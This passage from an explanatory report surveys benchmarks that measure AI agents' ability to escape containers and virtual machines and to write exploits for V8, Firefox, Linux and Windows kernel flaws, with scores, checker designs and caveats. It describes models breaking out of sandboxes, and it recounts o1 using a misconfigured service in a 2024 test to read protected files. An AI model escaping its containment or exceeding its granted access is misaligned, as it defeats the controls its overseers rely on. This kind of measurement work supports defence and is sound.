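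Counting crashes this way makes it harder to interpret how success changes with the token limit. As agents use more tokens, success rises to 100% on easy tasks but levels off on harder ones. The models may have reached the limit of their ability, or some agents may be in broken environments, where another 50 million tokens would not help. Marchand and colleagues therefore treat the levelling-off as inconclusive.

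None of Mythos Preview's recorded failures came from running out of tokens in a working environment, so its 84% score reflects how often it avoided a crash as well as how often it could find a way out. Restoring the environment after each crash would help separate the two, although the test would then allow more mistakes than most real targets do.

### What an escape says about real containers

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench contains a planted weakness, so the results show that an agent can exploit an existing weakness but not how often real containers have one. Many of the kernel and runtime flaws are years old, and a company that installs updates promptly should not have them.

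Configuration errors are a more realistic worry. AISI says they can easily arise in developers' tools, improvised tests and hastily built agents. According to Marchand and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 model was working on a security puzzle in a 2024 test when it found a badly configured management service on the test machine and used it to read protected files.

The test conditions also favour the agent, which has no deadline apart from the token limit and no security team watching for unusual commands. In a monitored system, its search for a weakness could expose it before it found one. However, the researchers used a simple harness, and they say that agents with persistent memory, web search or better planning might do better. The scores therefore measure neither the most the models can do nor how often an attack would succeed in a defended company.

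*SandboxBench*, an older benchmark from Inspect Evals, has 15 challenges, of which eight involve escape, three involve sending data past network filters, and four involve finding hidden passwords and other secrets. Seven of the escape challenges have a planted weakness. The eighth uses a default container with no planted weakness, as a control, because a test using only weakened containers cannot show whether an agent would escape a sound one. To pass, the agent must write a specified text to a file on the host, which is stricter than requiring it to read one.

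GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed the same five of the seven challenges with planted weaknesses, so the benchmark could not distinguish a small, cheap model from a much stronger one. One of the two failures is also weak evidence about skill, because the container lacked files the models needed to build their exploit. GPT-5 solved the SandboxEscapeBench task based on the same excessive permission in all five runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not escape from the control container, but this result covers only one model and one container.

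A more recent experiment gives better evidence about securely configured containers. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, describes 63 runs by four Claude models on 11 containers, nine misconfigured and two hardened. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 each escaped from all eight misconfigured containers in the main test, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. The weaker Haiku escaped from five of the eight. No model escaped from either hardened container.

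One of the hardened containers used an ordinary runtime with careful settings. The other added gVisor, which shields the host's kernel by handling many of the container's requests in a separate program. The result suggests that careful configuration stops the easy escapes, even against models that exploit common mistakes in less than a minute. It does not establish that the containers were secure, because each attempt had a budget of only $2, and when the stronger models could not escape a container, they stopped after trying 7 to 22 things.

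SandboxEscapeBench did not test gVisor or Firecracker, which runs programs in small, stripped-down virtual machines. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest providers of AI models typically rely on protections like these, while many open-source agents and developers' tools use plain Docker containers. The results apply most directly to those agents and tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside it as an extra layer.

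The benchmark can't show how much safety the stronger designs add, and other research rarely measures this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

Virtual machines can also fail to contain agents. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found three ways out of an ordinary virtual machine, even as he updated the software around it. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained.

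## Grading partial progress in browser-engine exploits

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, has a sandbox that, unlike a container, is a boundary inside a single program. An agent has to manipulate memory to get past it. Few models could do this in early 2026, so almost all of them would have scored zero on a test that counted only complete exploits. *ExploitBench*, which Lee and Brumley released in May 2026, records how far each agent gets.

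### Why V8 is a hard target

V8 runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format that lets browsers run programs written in other languages. Chrome, Edge, desktop applications such as Slack, and many web servers use V8. If an attacker takes over a website and adds hostile JavaScript to its pages, every visitor's browser will run that code, so a flaw in V8 can endanger people who only open a page.

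V8 also has to run this untrusted code quickly. While a page is open, V8 compiles the parts of the page's JavaScript that run most often into machine instructions, and it saves time by assuming that the data will keep the form it has had so far. A flaw in this process can make V8 treat one kind of object as another and read or write the wrong memory.

An attacker who finds such a flaw still faces several defences, including randomised addresses, checks for overwritten memory and the sandbox. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw in a deployed version of V8, even if the flaw is already public.

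The sandbox is a large region of memory that holds the page's JavaScript objects. These objects mostly refer to one another by their position within the region, so a corrupted reference usually still points inside it. The machine instructions that V8 runs are stored outside the region, so an attacker who can alter any object on the page may still be unable to run their own instructions.

The kernel enforces a container's boundary from outside, whereas V8 maintains its sandbox itself by the way it arranges and checks its own memory. In *ExploitBench*, the agent also starts with less access than in the container tasks, because the target runs only the JavaScript that the agent submits. The benchmark keeps the V8 sandbox on, as in ordinary Chrome, but leaves out Chrome's outer sandbox, which the agent would also have to escape in a real attack to reach the visitor's files.

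### What the agent receives

For each of the 41 flaws, the agent receives a short description of the flaw, the patch, and V8's source code from just before the patch. It doesn't receive a separate input that triggers the flaw, although many patches include a test that already triggers a basic capability.

The agent can modify and debug its own copy of V8, but the checker runs each submission on separate copies that the agent cannot change. The copies used to test for primitives and code execution are release builds with the usual defences on and a few functions added for the checks. The agent can submit as many scripts as it likes and keeps credit for everything it has demonstrated, so it can prove each primitive separately before combining them.

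### Sixteen capabilities in five tiers

Lee and Brumley divide an exploit into 16 capabilities and group these into five tiers, numbered from 5 (the easiest) to 1 (the hardest).

Tier 5 covers two capabilities: making V8 run the function that the patch changed, and making it run the changed lines. The agent has to read the patch and work out what JavaScript would reach that code. Lee and Brumley treat this tier as a minimum, because the patch reveals most of the answer.

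To reach tier 4, the agent has to trigger the flaw. The tier's three capabilities are causing a crash, producing a report from a memory-error detector, and making the flawed and fixed versions stop running in different ways. The agent now has to understand why the old code was wrong and make the error have a visible effect.

Tier 3 covers four primitives inside the sandbox: finding an object's address, making V8 treat chosen data as an object, reading chosen memory locations, and writing to them. The agent needs detailed knowledge of how V8 lays out objects in memory to turn a chance error into operations it can repeat and control.

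The five capabilities in tier 2 take the agent beyond the sandbox. Three reveal where certain parts of the process's memory are, which defeats address randomisation. The other two are reading and writing anywhere in that memory. To gain these capabilities, the agent has to understand how the code and data outside the sandbox depend on what is inside it, and find a place where that dependence is unsafe.

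In tier 1, the agent takes control of which instruction the processor runs next, then runs its own instructions. The primitives now have to work together in one script, and a mistake in any of them may crash the process before the exploit finishes.

Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd, and his post for the company describes how defenders respond to each tier. A security team would typically ask for a fix after seeing a crash, but without much urgency. It would give a tier 2 result high priority and would usually want a tier 1 flaw patched immediately. Brumley says people normally need years of specialised training to get from tier 4 to tier 1.

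### How the checkers work

*ExploitBench* has automatic checkers for every tier, and neither a person nor a language model judges the results.

For tier 5, the checker uses a version of V8 that records which lines run. For tier 4, it compares the flawed and fixed versions, much like the *CyberGym* checker.

The checker tests the primitives with challenges. For example, to test whether an agent can read memory outside the sandbox, the checker stores a random number there, gives the agent's code the location, and checks whether the code returns the number. Code that cannot read that location has almost no chance of returning the right number.

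In a separate test for code execution, the agent's instructions must request a harmless change from the operating system, and the request must include a random string. JavaScript cannot make this request, so the correct string proves that the agent ran its own instructions.

The checker runs the challenges in three rounds, with new random values and a new memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the agent passes all three. An agent therefore can't pass by finding an address once and writing it into its script. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none of them earned credit.

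Under this rule, an exploit that works in two rounds out of three also gets no credit. Lee and Brumley accept this drawback because they want to measure reliable exploits.

### Reading a flag or proving execution

*ExploitGym*, which also includes V8 flaws, uses a flag instead. Each target contains a small privileged program that prints the flag when an exploit runs it.

Lee and Brumley argue that checking for a flag measures something different, since agents can obtain the same kind of flag by using a debugging feature that ordinary users don't have, attacking a version with the sandbox turned off, or defeating every defence. The code-execution test in *ExploitBench* accepts only instructions that run on V8's main thread, which executes a page's JavaScript. A remote attacker would also have to gain control there.

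The stricter test can miss real successes because it rejects exploits that finish by starting an existing program or that run their instructions on a different thread. It also relies on a fact about V8, so a tester would need to find an equivalent for any other engine.

Lee and Brumley consider a flag better for counting how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution. A flag works on many types of software and does not restrict the agent's method. Proof at a set point is more useful for judging how close an agent has come to attacking a real browser. There was less reason to prefer such proof in the container tasks, because reading a protected file on the host is itself the harm that the container should prevent.

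### Where the models stopped

Lee and Brumley gave each of nine models three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each run. The table covers five of the models, running without coaching or their makers' own tools. For each tier, it counts the flaws on which a model demonstrated at least one of the tier's capabilities in any of its three runs. It lists the two tier 1 capabilities separately. The cost is the average for one run.

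| Model | Reached flawed code (tier 5) | Triggered flaw (tier 4) | Primitives inside sandbox (tier 3) | Primitives beyond sandbox (tier 2) | Took control (tier 1) | Code execution (tier 1) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
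| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

All nine models reached the changed code on at least 38 flaws. Five of the eight public models built primitives inside the sandbox, and only GPT-5.5 got beyond it. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 demonstrated every capability except code execution, which it achieved on the same flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

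Lee and Brumley say that the sandbox was no boundary for Mythos Preview, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it escaped. It had built primitives inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, so it failed to escape on 14.

When Mythos Preview completed an exploit, it usually had its first primitives within about 40 turns and achieved code execution between turns 110 and 200. Most of the work therefore came after the point where many of the other models stopped.

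Its 123 runs cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. The cost per flaw is far below Google's $10,000 reward, although a claimant must also be first and make the exploit work on Google's own test system.

At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits was better than those people had published for the same flaw. It worked almost every time, while the published ones worked only some of the time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. In his post for Bugcrowd, Brumley compares the model to a well-trained specialist but places it below the best human experts.

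### Which flaws were easier

The public models did best on WebAssembly flaws in which V8 confuses one type of data with another. WebAssembly has a small set of types, and the relevant code is in one area, so an agent with the patch can follow the whole path from the flaw to an exploit primitive.

Flaws in V8's compiler were much harder to exploit. The agent has to work out how several stages of optimisation interact, and when V8 will switch from interpreting a function to running the compiled version. The flaw often makes V8 produce incorrect instructions without an immediate memory error, so the agent may see no crash or detector report. No public model built a primitive from a compiler flaw.

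Mythos Preview's 18 successes were more varied. Six involved WebAssembly flaws, three involved compiler flaws, and nine involved flaws from an older set that Lee and Brumley list separately. Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of flaw matters much less once a model can reliably build primitives beyond the sandbox. The results fit that conclusion, but three successes are too few to show that compiler flaws are no harder for the model.

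### Why published counts differ

In Anthropic's account, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 flaws instead of 18. The higher count combines the ordinary runs with a second set in which the harness coached the agent, for example by prompting it to continue when it stopped early. The model succeeded on 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it. If both accounts cover the same runs, it exploited 13 flaws under both conditions, five only without coaching and three only with it. Because the higher count reflects six attempts per flaw, 18 is the fairer figure to compare with the table.

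The accounts of GPT-5.5 also disagree. Cheng and colleagues and Brumley both credit it with code execution on two flaws, while the paper reports one. Brumley also writes that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on about half the flaws, but the paper's table lists two out of 41. His figure is close to the number on which GPT-5.5 built primitives *inside* the sandbox with coaching (22) or OpenAI's tool (20), so he may have confused the two tiers.

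The sources also disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley say Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, giving Anthropic's account, say the company ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. If Anthropic's account is right, the Claude results are not fully independent, although the automatic checkers leave little room for generous marking.

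### Scores since May 2026

Most later reports use an average or a percentage instead of counting flaws. Lee and Brumley's leaderboard gives the average number of capabilities per run, out of 16. In May, Mythos Preview scored 9.55 without coaching and 9.90 with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the same measure as a fraction of the total.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports an average of 11.80 without coaching and 12.61 with it. The model achieved code execution in 54% of runs across the two conditions (222 of 410). Mythos Preview can have succeeded in at most 44% of its uncoached runs, because it never succeeded on 23 of the 41 flaws.

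The average alone can be misleading. Tiers 5, 4 and 3 contain nine capabilities in total, so a model that demonstrated all nine on every flaw but never left the sandbox would score 9, almost as high as Mythos Preview. The average also gives reaching the flawed code as much weight as taking control and running code, because each of these tiers has two capabilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for that model, 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. It doesn't define the percentage, which could be a share of capabilities or of successful exploits. Either way, GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score within four months of the benchmark's release. This suggests that all 41 flaws can lead to code execution, which the May results had left uncertain.

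Some of this progress could come from memory, because the flaws are public and some have published exploits. The random challenges stop an agent from reusing the addresses in a published exploit, but the agent can still remember the technique. Lee and Brumley saw agents use familiar techniques while working from the patch, and do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Brumley points to one flaw that Mythos Preview exploited when there was no public exploit to copy.

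OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, which used 20 severe V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's code-execution rate was 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits on its runs.

The drop from 100% to 39% does not measure memorisation, because the two tests differ in other ways. OpenAI says some of the newer flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. The newer test also includes official Chrome releases, and its percentage may not count the same thing as the older test's. GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, so it was not relying only on remembered exploits.

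### What graded scoring adds

Pass-or-fail scoring would have given all eight public models zero in the uncoached runs. The tiers distinguish Kimi K2.6, which could trigger flaws but not control them, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which built primitives on 16 flaws but could not escape the sandbox. Tiered scores can therefore show a developer that a model is approaching a dangerous capability before it produces a complete exploit.

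Graded scoring is also useful for training, which has both benefits and drawbacks. A model that rarely completes an exploit can still learn from credit for each primitive. Lee and Brumley note that developers increasingly use benchmarks to reward models, and they designed consistent checkers partly for this purpose. Brumley's employer, Bugcrowd, sells training environments for these skills, so it has a commercial interest in the approach.

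An agent can complete the tiers out of order, although Lee and Brumley say that each tier enables the next. In the run they describe in most detail, Mythos Preview built all four primitives inside the sandbox before it produced a crash that counted. An agent can also exploit some compiler flaws without first causing an obvious crash. A low score in tier 4 may therefore reflect the type of flaw more than a lack of skill.

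The list of capabilities also gives the agent some help, because it names the primitives to build and the checker confirms when each one works. An attacker would have to choose the route and test each part without that guidance.

The tier 3 primitives also depend on how V8 stores objects, so a tester would need a different list for a kernel or a photo-processing program. Brumley suspects that models that fail against V8 can already exploit less protected software, but *ExploitBench* has no such targets.

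Taking the best of three runs shows what a model can do at least once. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three runs on the flaws it fully exploited. The method also pools capabilities from different runs, so a model's total for one flaw may include partial successes that it never achieved in the same run.

Even an exploit that works in every run has worked on only one fixed version of V8. Lee and Brumley do not test whether it would work when the attacker is unsure which version a visitor is running, whether it could evade security software, or whether the attacker could keep access afterwards.

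## Exploiting known flaws in programs and operating-system kernels

*ExploitGym*, which appeared in the same month as *ExploitBench*, covers much more software than V8. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real flaws, all since patched, of which 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The programs include FFmpeg, which converts video, and OpenSSL, which encrypts network traffic.

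In *CyberGym*, the agent has to produce an input that triggers a flaw. In *ExploitGym*, it starts with that input and has to turn it into code execution.

### From a crash report to a task

Suppose the thumbnail program were open source, and an automated testing tool had found a picture that crashes it. The project's records would contain the picture, the faulty version of the code and eventually the patch. An evaluator could build an exploit task from these, but it would take some work.

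Wang and colleagues took most of the program flaws from *CyberGym*, which had collected them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source software. They added flaws found in the same projects by other means, such as reading the code. These came without a triggering input, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each and checked the results by hand. They left out programs that already let a script open files or start other programs, because an agent could get the flag from those without corrupting memory.

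V8's automated crash reports were harder to use because Google keeps the crashing inputs private. The researchers recovered those inputs from the tests that V8's developers add when they patch a flaw. Together with reports filed by people, these gave the researchers 403 candidates, of which 185 worked.

The kernel flaws come from Syzbot, which tests the kernel automatically and publishes a crashing program with each report, and KernelCTF, a Google programme to which security researchers submit working exploits. The KernelCTF entries contained too much information, so the test's designers cut each exploit down to a program that only triggers the flaw and removed the details of exploitation from the description.

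Wang and colleagues then rebuilt every program without the memory-error detectors that OSS-Fuzz compiles in. These detectors stop a program at its first illegal read or write, which works well for finding flaws but makes exploitation impossible, because an exploit needs the program to keep running past that error. Rebuilding often meant dealing with missing libraries and outdated build tools. The team also removed functions from V8's test program that would have let a script read files directly. After rebuilding V8 and the kernel, they ran each triggering input on the new build to confirm that the flaw was still there.

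The agent's last step is to get the flag. In the program and V8 tasks, the target runs as a user with almost no rights, and the agent has to make it run the privileged program that prints the flag. The kernel tasks are closer to container escapes. The agent can already run code as an ordinary user in a restricted sandbox inside a virtual machine, but it cannot open the storage device that holds the flag. Linux can give an ordinary user administrator's powers within a private area, but those powers do not extend to the device, so the agent has to gain kernel-level control.

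The agent receives the source code, the compiled target, a description of the flaw and the triggering input. Unlike agents in *ExploitBench*, it does not receive the patch by default. It can attack the live target as often as it likes and reset it after a crash. An attempt succeeds only if the agent obtains the flag and a language model judges that it used the intended flaw, because agents often reached the flag through a different one.

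### An unknown maximum score

Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. For example, the oversized picture might only overwrite memory that the thumbnail program never uses again, or the program might stop before an attacker can make use of the damage. The kernelCTF entries have known exploits, but many of the other tasks do not, and writing an exploit for each would have taken experts an enormous amount of time.

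Nobody therefore knows the highest possible score. An agent that exploits 157 flaws has a success rate of 17% if all 898 are exploitable, but more than 50% if only 300 are. Across all the runs in the paper, including some with longer time limits, the models exploited 239 different flaws, so the maximum in May was at least 239. One advantage of the missing solutions is that a model cannot have memorised an exploit that nobody has published.

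### Two hours with the defences off

In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours to exploit each flaw, with the defences off. The AI companies also switched off the filters that normally block such requests. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited.

| Model | Programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
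| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Mythos Preview exploited the most flaws overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel flaws as Mythos Preview did. Both models exploited 91 of the flaws, while Mythos Preview alone exploited another 56 and GPT-5.5 alone another 26. An attacker who could use both models would therefore exploit considerably more flaws than either model's score suggests.

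With its sandbox off, V8 was no harder to exploit than ordinary programs for the three best models. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the available flaws in each domain, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 exploited a slightly larger share in V8 than in programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as much harder, but the raw counts make it look that way partly because there are nearly three times as many program tasks.

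That does not mean V8 is as easy to attack as a typical program, because the two sets of flaws came from different sources. Within V8, the models did better on flaws that people had reported than on those found by automated testing. People tend to report flaws with an obvious security impact, whereas automated testing picks up any flaw that causes a crash.

One run shows how much work can be needed to turn an input that triggers a flaw into an exploit. GPT-5.4 received a five-line script that crashed V8 only in a debugging version with extra internal checks. In the ordinary version, the script produced a harmless error message. The model worked out that V8's compiler was making a false assumption about an object's type, and found a variation of the script that let it read memory that should have been off limits. It extended this into a way to read any memory, and then into code execution.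 Google's tester had reported the flaw after the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have remembered a solution. When the researchers turned the defences back on, the model could no longer achieve code execution.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the older Opus 4.6. It often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable, and averaged 14 minutes per task compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Some of these decisions may have been right. Correctly ruling out a harmless crash would be useful to a security team, but the benchmark cannot give credit for it because nobody knows which crashes are harmless.

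Giving up early also saved money. Opus 4.7 cost about $3 per task, or roughly $440 per exploited flaw, while Opus 4.6 cost $22 per task and about $1,300 per exploited flaw. GPT-5.5 cost more per task than either, at about $35, but less per exploited flaw, at about $260. Wang and colleagues give no cost for Mythos Preview.

Conditions differed slightly between models. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself. Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. It is unclear how much the file helped, but it would have to have helped a great deal to explain a tenfold lead over Opus 4.6.

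### Why kernel flaws are harder

GPT-5.4 exploited about 7% of the program flaws and 8% of the V8 flaws, but only one of the 193 kernel flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why the kernel flaws were harder to exploit.

An attacker who corrupts memory needs to know what sits next to the part they corrupt. The thumbnail program handles one picture at a time, so its memory is laid out in much the same way on each run. The kernel serves every program on the machine from a common pool of memory, so other programs keep changing the layout by requesting and releasing memory while the agent tries to arrange it.

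Many kernel flaws also depend on timing. Two operations have to overlap in a particular order, perhaps within a tiny fraction of a second. The attacker can influence that order but not fully control it, so a correct exploit can still fail most of the time.

Kernels also differ between machines. A different version or different settings can change a kernel's behaviour so much that the agent needs a new strategy, and a technique it learned from a published exploit may not work.

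Finally, the agent gets little feedback, because a failed kernel exploit may crash the whole machine and leave little evidence of the cause. Inspecting a running kernel requires special preparation, such as a second machine to watch the first. *ExploitGym* lets the agent reset a crashed target, so the agent loses time but can continue the run, whereas a failed attempt often ended the run in SandboxEscapeBench.

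Wang and colleagues treat success on the kernel tasks as an especially important sign of advanced ability. By that measure, OpenAI's models improved very quickly. The tested version of GPT-5.4 exploited 1 kernel flaw, and the tested version of GPT-5.5, dated seven weeks later, exploited 22. The number of exploited program flaws did not quite double.

### Turning the defences back on

Attackers rarely face software with its defences off. For each type of target, Wang and colleagues chose two common defences that they could switch on or off. The first, randomised memory addresses, is the same for all three types, and the second varies. For programs, it is stack canaries, which are secret values next to important data. An overflow that reaches the data usually changes the canary first, and the program stops when it detects the change. For V8, the second defence is its sandbox. For the kernel,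 it is a restriction that prevents ordinary users from creating private areas in which they act as administrator, which puts some of the kernel's code out of their reach.

The researchers then turned the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved. In the table, the first number is how many tasks the model solved without defences, and the second is how many of those it also solved with them.

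| Model | Programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models solved none. Standard defences eliminated more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's successes and more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's. The models that still succeeded either discovered the randomised addresses or did without them, and in V8 they used known weaknesses in the sandbox.

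Mythos Preview exploited 45 of the 898 flaws, or 5%, with the defences on. The rerun covered only the 157 flaws that the model had already exploited, so 29% (45 of 157) is the share of those successes that still worked with the defences on, not the model's success rate against defended software. The true rate could be somewhat higher than 5%, because the rerun left out the 741 flaws that the model had failed to exploit, and it might succeed on a second attempt at those where it had narrowly run out of time, even with the defences on.

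Some of the lost successes may be due to chance rather than the defences, because an agent that exploits a flaw once will not necessarily do so again under the same conditions. A second run of the solved tasks with the defences still off would have shown how many successes disappear by chance, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the defences, although chance is unlikely to account for most of the fall from 107 to 25.

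For Mythos Preview, V8 exploits survived more often than program exploits (45% against 23%), even though V8 has more elaborate defences. One likely reason is that a JavaScript engine runs a script supplied by the attacker, which can read an address from memory, calculate with it and use the result in a single run. A malicious image file has to contain everything in advance, so its author has to allow for addresses that change each time. GPT-5.5 did not show the same pattern, as only three of its 27 successful V8 exploits survived.

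The kernel results mix two effects. Randomised addresses make a flaw harder to exploit, but blocking the private areas may stop the agent from reaching the flawed code at all. Skill would not help in the second case, so an exploit that no longer succeeds does not always indicate a limit to the model's ability.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in *ExploitBench* but only 38 of the 185 V8 flaws in *ExploitGym*, where the V8 sandbox was off. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes *ExploitBench* as the harder of the two because it leaves more defences on, including that sandbox. *ExploitBench* gives the agent the patch and three attempts, which may help explain the higher success rate. Its flaws may also be more exploitable, and the choice of flaws can affect success rates as much as the defences do.

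### Later scores from OpenAI

OpenAI has since reported much higher scores. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained for security work, which only approved organisations can use. The model scored 48.5% on *ExploitGym*, according to Park (2026), *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, a Korean forum post that compiles figures from the announcement and the system card. Its general-purpose base model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.4% in a version that refuses fewer requests, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Cyber therefore came from a better general model, and the specialised training added about six percentage points.

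The rise from Mythos Preview's 17.5% to 48.5% in six months probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI's tests seem to have been more generous than the original experiment in May. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the flaws in that experiment. In June, OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. More time, more attempts or a better harness could each explain GPT-5.5's higher score in June.

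OpenAI's own figures are also inconsistent over time. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on *ExploitGym* than GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). But the November score for GPT-5.6-Cyber is seven points below its predecessor's June score. Scores from different months may not be comparable, though scores that OpenAI published together probably are.

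The tasks, at least, appear to be the same. The June figure for GPT-5.5 matches 233 out of 898, and the more precise November figure for GPT-6 Astra, 42.43%, matches 381 out of 898. On that basis, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 435 of the flaws. Park describes the measure as success with the designated flaw, so the 435 should not include flags captured in other ways. In that case, nearly half the flaws in *ExploitGym* are exploitable with the defences off, far more than the 239 that the May experiments could confirm.

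GPT-6 Cyber scored 36.94% on a hardened version of the benchmark with randomised addresses, stack canaries and the V8 sandbox, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.69%. Both scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 896, which suggests that OpenAI ran nearly the whole benchmark with defences on. If so, the scores are actual success rates against defended targets, unlike the results of the rerun in May. GPT-6 Cyber would also have exploited more flaws with these defences on than Mythos Preview did with all of them off, though the conditions may have been easier in other ways.

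OpenAI has also built RemoteExploitBench, in which an agent attacks server applications over a network using known flaws. The applications include GitLab, which programmers use to share code, and the database PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 94.7% of the tasks and failed only one, so there must have been 19. With so few tasks, the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do against server software in general.

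### Anthropic's Firefox 147 task

Mythos Preview scored much higher on a different test of known flaws, in which Anthropic had it develop exploits for the JavaScript engine in Firefox 147. By then the model had saturated nearly all existing cybersecurity benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber section of its system card. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of 250 trials, compared with 0.8% (two trials) for Opus 4.6.

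The target ran without the browser's outer sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to escape. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as 181 working exploits and describes the harness as having no defences.

Mythos Preview's 72.4% on Firefox is also the percentage of trials that succeeded, not the percentage of flaws it could exploit, since a model can use one reliable exploit in many trials. *ExploitGym* counts flaws, and each of Mythos Preview's 157 successes there involved a separate task.

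The Firefox result is more useful for comparing two generations of models under the same conditions. Successes rose from 2 to 181 on Firefox and from 15 to 157 in *ExploitGym*. Cheng and colleagues say the Firefox findings agree with those from *ExploitBench*, where only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards primitives.

### KEX-bench and single kernel primitives

*ExploitGym* gives no credit to an agent that builds a primitive in the kernel but never reaches the flag. In contrast, each of the 45 tasks in KEX-bench, which Jang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, requires only one named primitive, not a complete exploit.

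The tasks use 40 published flaws, half in Linux and half in Windows. Each of the 25 Linux tasks requires one of four primitives: revealing the kernel's randomised address, making the processor jump to an address the checker chose, reading a monitored block of kernel memory, or overwriting such a block. All 20 Windows tasks require a single primitive, writing a chosen value to a chosen location in kernel memory. Jang and colleagues picked it because attackers have well-established ways to use it to gain administrator rights.

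The checkers work much like those in *ExploitBench*. For a reading task, part of the checker sits inside the kernel and plants new random numbers in memory each time the machine starts, and the agent must report one of them. For a Windows task, a second virtual machine inspects the memory of the first, even after a crash, and checks for the exact value in the exact place, so crashing the kernel is not enough. To validate the Linux checkers, the researchers used 108 test cases, including deliberate attempts to fool the checkers, and all 324 runs gave the expected result.

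Agents in KEX-bench work through a fixed set of tools instead of an ordinary command line. They can read code, run programs on the target and debug it, with a limit of 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows. Agents receive the patch and a description of the flaw, and one version of each task also includes an input that triggers the flaw.

With the triggering input, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 31 of the 45 tasks. It built the required primitive in 23 of the 25 Linux tasks, but had exploited just one of the 193 kernel flaws in *ExploitGym*. The patch, the debugging tools and the hand-picked set of flaws must account for some of this gap. A single primitive is also only part of an exploit. An agent that can leak an address with one flaw and overwrite memory with another may not be able to do both with the same flaw and then take control.

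Opus 4.6 solved only eight of the 20 Windows tasks. Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, so the agent must work from the compiled version, which is much harder to read. The Windows tasks also require a different primitive and come with different tools. Jang and colleagues warn against treating the gap as evidence that Windows is more secure.

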